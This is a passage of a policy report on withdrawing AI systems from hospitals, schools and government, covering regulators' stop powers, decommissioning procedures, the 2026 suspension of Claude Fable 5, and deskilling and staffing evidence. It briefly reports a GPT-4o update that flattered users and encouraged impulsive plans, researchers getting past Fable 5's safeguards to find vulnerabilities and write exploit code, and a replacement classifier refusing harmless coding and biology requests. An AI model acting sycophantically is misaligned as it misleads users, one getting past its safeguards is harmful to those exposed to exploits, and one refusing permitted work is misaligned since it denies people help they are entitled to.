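These authorities can demand documents, data sets and source code. They also accept complaints from anyone, so patients and parents can complain without going through the hospital or school. But a country has to set up its authority first. The European Commission's undated page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline for appointing authorities was 2 August 2025. More countries may have appointed one since the page was written.

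Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as marking and triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The authorities' powers started earlier, on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. For now, an authority can evaluate whether a system complies with the Act, but the high-risk requirements it would most want to enforce aren't yet binding. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

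The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before these dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same. A private hospital might therefore keep an old system outside these rules indefinitely, and its provider would have a reason to avoid redesigning it. Embedded systems with long-standing faults are most likely to benefit from this exemption.

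### Who can stop an AI system in the United States

The FDA's powers cover AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. The FDA can order one under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but rarely does. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering the company a hearing, the agency can extend the order to a recall.

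Unlike Article 26 of the EU Act, Section 518(e) contains something close to the decision rule. The FDA cannot order a recall from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be a greater health risk than leaving it in use. The initial order to stop using the device has no such condition. Section 518(e) doesn't apply to software that isn't a medical device, which generally includes tools for billing or writing up visits.

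Federal agencies have separate rules for their own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, gave them a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. If a use of high-impact AI does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, but the memorandum does not spell out what "safely" requires.

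The test is whether the agency has followed the required practices, so a system could pass and still do more harm than the service it replaced. However, agencies must also write an impact assessment that considers the effects of both using the AI and not using it. This comes close to requiring agencies to provide $w$ before deployment, when it is useful.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. Waivers make sense for an agency that cannot safely stop at once, but they become easier to justify the more an agency depends on a system. An agency that let its fallback disappear would therefore have a better case than one that had paid to keep it.

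The year ended in April 2026. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had introduced all the required practices and had no active high-risk uses that failed to comply. This is the department's own account. The memorandum requires an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, but agencies must still apply the safeguards to them where practicable. The memorandum does not cover private hospitals, local schools or national security systems. National security systems fall under other policies, including the presidential memorandum NSPM-11.

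### Many people can stop a system, but nobody has to replace it

A few years from now, when all these duties apply, schools in an EU country might use a marking tool that a company has built on its own general-purpose AI model. A teacher could override a single mark. The school authority would have to suspend the tool if it seemed to present a risk. The company could disable it for every customer in an afternoon. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise the company, because it built both the model and the tool, while a national authority would supervise the schools.

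If the tool is shut down during exam season, someone has to find teachers to mark the papers by hand. That job falls to the school authority, because it probably has a general duty under national law to provide education. The company and the two regulators have no such duty, and the articles that allow or oblige them to stop the tool do not require them to help the schools cope.

The opposite failure is also possible, with everyone waiting for someone else to act. A national authority with concerns about the company can ask the AI Office to intervene. The Omnibus gives the office up to four months to say whether it will, and an entire exam season could pass in that time.

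The law's deadlines also don't depend on how long a service needs to recover. In an earlier example, retraining enough nurses to rank emergency patients by hand took nine months. Under Article 79, an authority could order the ranking software removed within 15 working days. It could instead order a correction that keeps the software running with tighter checks, and a sensible authority probably would. But the article doesn't require it to find out first how many nurses can still rank patients by hand.

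## Switching the system off

Staff who carry out a shutdown order need to know what to do and in what order. The Australian government's technical standard for AI includes a procedure for this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* introduces its three parts: Statement 40 on planning, Statement 41 on the shutdown itself, and Statement 42 on final documentation and reporting. They apply to the entire production system, so an agency that deletes a model but leaves its data feeds and user accounts active has not finished.

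The procedure works best for a planned retirement. When a mistake is discovered late, there may be no time to plan, and the service also has to correct past decisions. Statements 40 and 41 do not cover those corrections.

### Where the system runs and what depends on it

The first criterion in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an agency to define which components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why. To do that, the agency needs a list of every place the system runs. For example, a hospital group that uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency would know about the copies it bought. It might not know that the ambulance service's dispatch product uses the same underlying model under another name, or that a doctor has written a script to request rankings for a research project.

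The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave advice on this kind of search when Anthropic took its newest models offline in June 2026. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends searching for a model's aliases as well as its name, and checking the routing rules that decide which model answers a request and the settings that choose a backup model when the first one fails. It also advises companies to check test systems as well as live ones, and to find out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. Statement 40 gives no method for such a search, which is also a problem for the Pentagon as it looks for Claude in its contractors' software. A supplier may refuse to answer unless its contract or the law requires it to.

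The second criterion requires an impact analysis, which should identify dependencies, risks and any alternatives the agency needs to keep its service going. In the hospital group, nurses read the rankings at the front desk, another program uses them to reserve beds, and managers use the monthly totals to plan night shifts. Someone has to work out how a missing ranking would affect each of these uses. If the waiting-room screen sorts patients by score and treats a blank as zero, switching off the software will send every new patient to the bottom of the list. Staff won't find this problem in the contract, but they could find it by running an hour's trial with made-up patients.

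### A separate decision for each use

The group can then choose suspension, rollback, substitution or withdrawal for each use. Suppose the software ranks patients over 75 with chest pain too low. The nurses could start ranking everyone over 75 by hand tomorrow, and add the other patients as each hospital finishes retraining. Managers planning night shifts can switch to plain attendance figures, which need no AI. The ambulance service has to make its own choice, but the group should tell it about the fault today.

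The order of the shutdown depends largely on which other systems use the software's output. The program that reserves beds relies on the software's patient rankings, so the group has to arrange for nurses to request beds directly before it disconnects the software. Otherwise, nurses may rank patients well while nobody reserves beds for them.

Gartner, a consultancy, advised customers of Fable 5 not to rely on the provider's automatic replacement model, even though substitution can look like the easiest choice. It recommended choosing a replacement according to the risk of each task, and pausing any task that could not tolerate lower quality. Greenberg Traurig likewise warns that a replacement may need its own validation and legal review first. Without these checks, a hospital could easily replace one poorly tested model with another.

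Statement 40's last criterion requires the agency to tell all affected parties about the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects, and to offer information about alternatives. Its examples are employees, partners and users. Patients whom the software ranked are none of these in the ordinary sense, but an agency could and should read "all affected parties" to include them.

### A stop without notice: Claude Fable 5

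Neither Statement 40 nor Statement 41 provides for an emergency stop. Statement 40 sets no minimum notice, so an agency could rush through the planning in an afternoon, but the statement does not specify which steps can wait until after the system is off. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide that for themselves in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

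The Commerce Department issued the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models, including its competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the order appropriate and said Anthropic was responsible for fixing any weakness (Willing, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, 2026).

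The order's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). So federal health officials, for instance, presumably had no formal opportunity to say which hospitals would lose the model.

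Customers mostly moved to other models. Anthropic told developers that new sessions would open with the user's default model or with Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and that sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* on the Estonian news site am.ee. Software that called Fable 5 directly stopped working until somebody changed it. Intermediaries that sold access to the model had to cut it off too. One of them, Vercel, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Some customers asked for refunds, with more success in the EU than in the United States, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*.

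Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government partly relaxed the order on 26 June by letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, so hardly anyone can have reorganised a service around it. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. A British member of parliament claimed that UK hospitals were piloting the model but named none, and a hospital in a pilot should still have its old procedure. The case is therefore weak evidence that services can cope with losing an embedded system, but it is strong evidence that they might have to do so without notice, because a hospital that had dismantled its old procedure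 years earlier would have received the same message that Friday evening.

The model that came back was also slightly different. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anyone who resumes using an AI system after a suspension should therefore test it again, even if it has the same name.

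### How the location of the copies affects speed

Anthropic could end access to Fable 5 because the model was *hosted*, meaning it ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and customers reached it over the internet. A provider can change or stop a hosted model for everyone without changing anything on customers' computers.

The fastest well-documented reversal of this kind is OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025 and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late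 that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback. They began the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours, mainly to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

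OpenAI made the repair less than a week after release because it controlled the service and still had a working earlier version. A hospital that discovers a mistake late is less likely to have such a version.

Software installed on customers' machines can take much longer to repair. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. The failure shows the difficulty, although the file was not AI. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the file went out at 04:09 UTC and that the company reversed the change at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then.

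A machine that crashed each time it started might never stay on long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to try a restart first. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a special recovery mode, find the right folder, delete the file and start the computer again. Where staff have to repair each machine by hand, the time needed is roughly

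$$t = \frac{N m}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of machines, $m$ the time per machine and $k$ the number of technicians. A hospital group with 5,000 crashed computers, 15 minutes of work on each and 20 technicians would need about 63 hours of work from every technician, or eight working days.

A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. More than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include machines that had never crashed, so the crashed ones recovered more slowly than the figures suggest. Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main software, but they did not have the same control over the type of file that failed. A deployer that believes it has frozen an AI system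 at a tested version should find out whether the provider can still change some part of it.

The provider has even less control over *downloaded weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. The provider can remove its download page, warn users and withdraw the licence, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has them. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in this way.

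A provider cannot switch off model weights that others have downloaded, but each deployer can still delete its own copy or return to an older file it has kept. It can do this without asking anyone, and no foreign government can disable its model through the provider. A health ministry therefore has to decide which risk is worse. If 100 hospitals use one hosted model, the provider can stop a dangerous fault in all of them within hours, but it can also leave all of them without the model. If each hospital runs downloaded weights, nobody can cut them all off at once, and the ministry has to trust 100 separate teams to carry out a recall.

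### Checking that it is off and keeping the evidence

Access to a system can continue for some time after an announcement that it is off, so the announcement alone is not enough. On the evening of the order, the software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and returned an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order. He tested only one account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

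The hospital group could run the same kind of test from every place on its list. It should also check the screens that staff use, which may still show yesterday's scores, or new rankings if the supplier has switched to another model without saying so. Untested rankings from an unknown model could be worse than the faulty ones. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies to disable the computing resources dedicated to the AI system, but it has no separate criterion for checking that every route to the system is closed.

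Statement 41 also requires agencies to preserve all records related to the system for later audits and inquiries, to wipe servers and storage, and to end cloud services so that no data remains on them. An agency has to copy the records before wiping anything. The faulty model may also be worth keeping, on a computer that no clinician can access, because investigators may want to rerun old cases on it. The statement doesn't specify whether a model counts as a record. A hospital that uses a hosted model can keep the outputs but depends on the provider to keep the model.

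The records make it possible to trace past mistakes. If the hospital group sees 100,000 emergency patients a year, the fault lasted three years, and 2 percent of patients were over 75 with chest pain, reviewers have 6,000 cases to check. At ten minutes each, deciding whom to call back would take 1,000 hours, or about two months for four people. If the group kept its logs for only six months, it has the software's rankings for about 1,000 of these patients. For the other 5,000, the medical notes may show that a patient waited three hours, but not whether the software or a busy night caused the delay.

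### What remains afterwards

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses "debris" for the effects of an AI system that continue after its removal. Some of it remains in files, where the system's classifications look like ordinary facts. If the hospital group trains a new model on its old records, the model may learn from three years of faulty rankings. Routines can also outlast the system, as when a form still has a box for a score that nobody produces. Staff may have lost skills, and the public may have lost trust. People whom the system harmed may still be waiting for help that nobody in the institution has the job of providing.

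Frimpong's best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority flagged possibly fraudulent applications with a self-learning algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of which had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the algorithm went out of use. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials made the accusations and demanded the money, so removing the algorithm earlier would probably have prevented only part of the harm.

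There is much less evidence from his other case, in which Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account describes how three years with the tool affected the company's later hiring, and that any lasting effect is an inference.

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for dealing with debris. An institution first defines what triggers a withdrawal, then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, and documents what people actually used the system for. It reviews incidents, checks its data for contamination, and looks for leftover routines, lost skills, distrust and unfair effects. It then gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names someone responsible for the remaining risks, makes corrections, informs the public and records what it has learned. Each step lists documents that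 an auditor could ask for, such as a comparison of working procedures before and after the withdrawal.

This proposal goes well beyond Statements 40 and 41 in its treatment of past decisions, but Frimpong reports no institution that has tried it. Nobody yet knows how long it takes, what it costs or whether it finds faults that an ordinary inquiry would miss. It also has no deadlines. Compensation comes at step 8 and a responsible officer at step 9, but somebody has to be in charge from the start, and an injured patient should not have to wait for all the earlier steps.

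Frimpong's more basic objection is that an institution following the protocol would have to produce the evidence most likely to count against it in court. Few would do this voluntarily, and those that did would probably have the least to hide. The proposed answer is that regulators or large buyers require the protocol and the law protects honest disclosure, as it does in aviation. That protection could make it harder for injured patients to prove their claims. Lawmakers might avoid this by shielding the nurse or engineer who reports a mistake while leaving the hospital liable for it.

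The check on whether staff can still do the work without the AI comes at step 6. A review after the shutdown may be early enough for records and public trust. But before a hospital disconnects the software, it needs to know whether its nurses can rank emergency patients without it, because the next patient may arrive a few minutes later.

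## Healthcare: treating patients after the AI is withdrawn

Hospitals already have plans, called *downtime procedures*, for working without their computers. If the electronic records fail, nurses switch to paper forms, print medication lists from a computer that holds a recent copy of the records, and phone the laboratory for results. When the system comes back, staff type in what they wrote on paper.

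Hospitals wrote most of these plans for outages of a few hours, such as those caused by an overnight software upgrade. Cyberattacks have forced some hospitals to plan for longer outages. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has advised them since 2023 to prepare for four weeks or more without critical technology. In May 2024 a ransomware attack cut Ascension, a large American hospital chain, off from its electronic records for about five weeks.

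Even a four-week plan assumes that the system will return. Until then, the hospital can postpone operations that aren't urgent. Suppose it normally does 100 operations a week and has to postpone 10 of them each week while the system is off. After four weeks, 40 patients are waiting. Once the system is back, the hospital can clear the list in eight weeks by doing 105 operations a week. If the system never returns, the list grows by 10 a week until the hospital finds more staff or accepts that it will treat fewer people.

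A downtime drill also assumes that doctors and nurses can still judge a patient themselves and only need paper to record their decisions. When a hospital withdraws an AI system, the records still work, but staff have to make judgements that the software used to make. Paper forms don't help a nurse who can no longer judge how urgent a case is.

### How hard each use is to remove

Note-taking aids are the easiest to remove, because doctors can still type their own notes. The hospital mainly loses time. If the aid lets a doctor see 23 patients a day instead of 20, a clinic with 10 such doctors loses 30 appointments a day from the first day without it, and has to cancel some that patients have already booked.

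Alarms and risk scores are harder to withdraw if staff have stopped doing something because of them. A ward that kept its normal rounds after buying a sepsis alarm such as Epic's can turn the alarm off immediately, but if managers cut the night rounds because they relied on the alarm, they need to bring those nurses back first. Software that ranks emergency patients replaces a nurse's decision altogether, so removing it means retraining staff.

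Systems that schedule staff and beds may be the hardest to remove, although hardly anyone thinks of them as medical. A good forecast of who will go home tomorrow lets a hospital keep fewer beds empty. In an invented hospital with 500 beds, planners working by hand kept 60 beds free in case they were wrong, and the software let them keep only 25. Without it, the hospital has to hold 35 fewer patients at any time. The average number of patients in a hospital, $L$, equals the number admitted per day, $\lambda$, times the average length of stay in days, $W$. With an average stay of five days,

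$$\Delta\lambda = \frac{\Delta L}{W} = \frac{35}{5} = 7,$$

so the hospital must admit seven fewer patients a day, or about 2,550 a year. Retraining the planners would restore some of this only if they became better at forecasting than they were before.

Image reading can require both skill and extra hours. Researchers have measured the skill in colonoscopy and the hours in breast screening.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

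In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in the job for an average of almost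 28 years.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused all of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill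 in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. The patients may have differed too. The researchers could not fully adjust for such differences because they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season as another possible explanation.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier. One explanation is that busier days or healthier patients lowered the rate across all examinations, and the AI then raised it by about three points. Another is that the doctors had become less attentive and the AI made up for only half of the loss. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a group of doctors who worked through the same months without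 ever using the software.

A newer trial came closer to a real withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is quicker to collect than the adenoma rate but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

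The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was withdrawn. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Their final rate was higher than their first because three doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase, not because the doctors had really improved. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

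This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, their rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as much as in Poland. These doctors had also used the AI for months, whereas a hospital that discovers a fault late may have used it for many years.

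Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. At a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, doctors also alternated between working with and without it, but their unaided detection rate did not decline in three years, according to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). This is some evidence against the explanation, though three years of practice could have improved their skills enough to hide a loss.

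For a hospital deciding whether to switch the software off, how quickly the doctors' own detection rate recovers matters more than how far it fell. If the Polish figures are taken at face value and the doctors stay at 22.4 percent without the AI, switching it off means that about 29 fewer patients in every 1,000 have an adenoma found. If the doctors return to 28.4 percent, about 31 more do, and the hospital would be better off without the AI even if the AI had no fault.

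None of these studies included doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the start. The least experienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 examinations, so they had some unaided skill. Doctors who have always used AI may lack that skill, and there will be more of them every year.

A hospital can measure how well its own doctors perform with and without the AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, recommend checking the two separately and having doctors practise regularly with the AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should now test them, which seems the right way to read it. Planning a withdrawal on the assumption that doctors always lose a fifth of their detection rate would be a mistake, though a smaller one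 than assuming that they lose nothing.

### The hours needed to read mammograms without AI

Even if a hospital's doctors still have the skills to do the work, there may be too few of them. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

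Radiologists made 61,248 readings for 53,043 women in the AI group and 109,692 readings for 52,872 women in the other group, so the AI saved 44 percent of the work. If a programme had to return to double reading, the extra readings per woman would be

$$\frac{109{,}692}{52{,}872} - \frac{61{,}248}{53{,}043} \approx 2.07 - 1.15 = 0.92.$$

A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would need 92,000 more readings. The MASAI researchers assumed that radiologists do 50 readings an hour but did not time them, according to Springer Medicine. At that speed, the extra readings would take 1,840 hours a year, or roughly the work of one radiologist reading full-time.

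The programme would need 18 more readers if each read 5,000 screening mammograms a year. Of the 16 radiologists who took part in MASAI, 11 read more than that. One extra radiologist would be enough only if they spent the whole week reading mammograms, which radiologists don't do.

How long it takes to find enough radiologist time to replace the AI depends on what happened to the hours it saved. If the old team is still there, 16 radiologists could each read for about two more hours a week, and the programme could return to double reading within days. They would have to take those hours from something else. AJMC, an American health-care publication, quotes the researcher Jessie Gommers as saying that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and so shorten waiting times. If a hospital uses the saved hours this way, withdrawing the AI lengthens waiting times again.

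If the old readers have retired and nobody has replaced them, the programme has to recruit. Hiring a qualified radiologist from another hospital might take six months, including the notice period. Training a new specialist takes at least five years in Sweden. One programme could manage with hiring alone, but a fault in widely used software would force every programme to recruit at the same time. Sweden screens about a million women a year and already has too few specialists, according to Health Imaging. If the whole country had used AI in this way and had to stop, it would need about 184 more readers at 5,000 mammograms each, and hospitals could not get them by hiring from one another.

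Some programmes would start from a worse position than the trial did. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff. If they withdrew it, they would have to return to double reading, for which they may never have had enough radiologists.

While it recruits, the programme has to choose whom to screen and how. The staff it needed under AI can make about 115,000 readings a year, but double reading for all 100,000 women takes 207,000. If the programme uses two readers for everyone, it can screen about 56,000 women a year. The other 44,000 have to wait, which is about 22,000 women over six months.

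The programme could instead have one radiologist read each mammogram, which its staff can manage with some time to spare. Earlier research suggests that a second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so six months of single reading would miss about 22 cancers that a second reader would have found. Single reading is still probably better than leaving 22,000 women unscreened for months, about 110 of whom would have a cancer that double reading could find. The programme could use the spare time to give women at high risk a second reading.

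### What patients lose when a good system goes

The staffing calculation leaves out the cancers that the AI helped to find. Radiologists in MASAI found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. After going back to double reading, a programme screening 100,000 women a year would therefore find about 140 fewer cancers each year, even if it had all the radiologists it needed. The plausible range is about 45 to 250.

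The harm this would do is harder to estimate. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors would have found some of them at the next screening in time to treat them, and others might never have caused trouble. Cancers that appear between two screenings are a better test, because they include dangerous ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that the AI was not much worse than a second reader on this measure, but it does not yet provide evidence about deaths.

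The trial data also contain a hint of the kind of fault that might be discovered late. Radiologists with the AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be difficult to see on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. This difference may well be due to chance too, but suppose larger studies confirmed it after every programme had adopted the software. Radiologists with the AI also found 85 more cancers of other types, so withdrawing it would help some women with lobular cancer but harm a much larger group with other cancers. It would make more sense to keep the AI and bring back the second reader for women whose cancers it was likely to miss, if anyone could identify them, though this would take some of the hours the programme had saved.

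When the software failed to analyse 342 mammograms in MASAI's AI group, the trial fell back on ordinary double reading. This was easy because half of the women in the trial were getting it anyway. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so all of them kept in practice at reading without AI. They read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, although they could already see its risk score. A programme that gave AI to everyone could keep this reading order, but it would lose the regular sessions without AI.

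### Giving back waiting time: the kidney formula

Past harm has to be repaired separately. American medicine has tried to do this on a large scale after removing race from a formula for kidney function. The formula was not AI, but laboratories had built it into their software, and doctors relied on its results for decades.

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A formula turns this level and the patient's age and sex into a score, and a low score means poor function. The version researchers published in 2009 multiplied the score by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in their data had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's body.

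The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a transplant. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis starts to collect waiting time for a kidney when their kidney function score falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose score would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9, and could not start collecting waiting time until the score without the multiplier fell to 17.3. If that score was falling by three points a year, the patient lost about 11 months of waiting time.

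In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not include race. Replacing the old formula was unusually easy because laboratories could use the same blood test and nobody had to relearn a skill. On average, the new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others.

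Replacing the formula did not correct the waiting list, so the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, took two further steps. In 2022 it barred hospitals from using formulas that included race to list patients. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find the Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to apply for credit for the waiting time those patients had missed. Thousands of patients received this credit.

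The repair was possible because the old creatinine results were still in the medical records. A hospital could put them into a formula that left out race and see when each patient should have qualified. An AI model may use hundreds of inputs, and a hospital that kept only the model's final scores could not make the same correction.

Many patients still did not benefit from the correction. Some had died or become too ill for a transplant before the rule changed. The correction also applied only to people on the waiting list, which excluded patients who had never reached it because a doctor saw a healthy-looking score and did not refer them to a specialist. The number of donated kidneys did not increase, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else. This was fair, because the multiplier had put those other patients ahead by mistake, but it may have been hard to explain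 to someone who had already waited four years.

Lost waiting time is also easier to make up for than most other harm caused by a faulty system. If software ranks a patient with a heart attack too low and she waits three hours, the hospital can later offer her a follow-up appointment and perhaps compensation, but the damage to her heart is permanent.

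## Education: withdrawing AI from schools

Switching an AI system off is usually easier in a school than in a hospital. If a tutoring program fails, the teacher can hand out a worksheet and repeat the lesson later if it goes badly. Making up for past harm is harder. If a pupil learns little mathematics for three years before anyone notices, she is past the age when that material is normally taught, and her teachers already have another class to teach.

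### South Korea's AI textbooks

In June 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would start using AI textbooks in 2025. These programs adjust exercises to each pupil's level and pace, and show the teacher the pupils' progress. According to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*, the first ones covered mathematics, English, computer science and, in special education, Korean. The ministry chose to start with the third and fourth years of primary school and the first years of lower and upper secondary school. It planned to add most other subjects by 2028, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. The programs would have the legal status of textbooks, so schools would have to use them.

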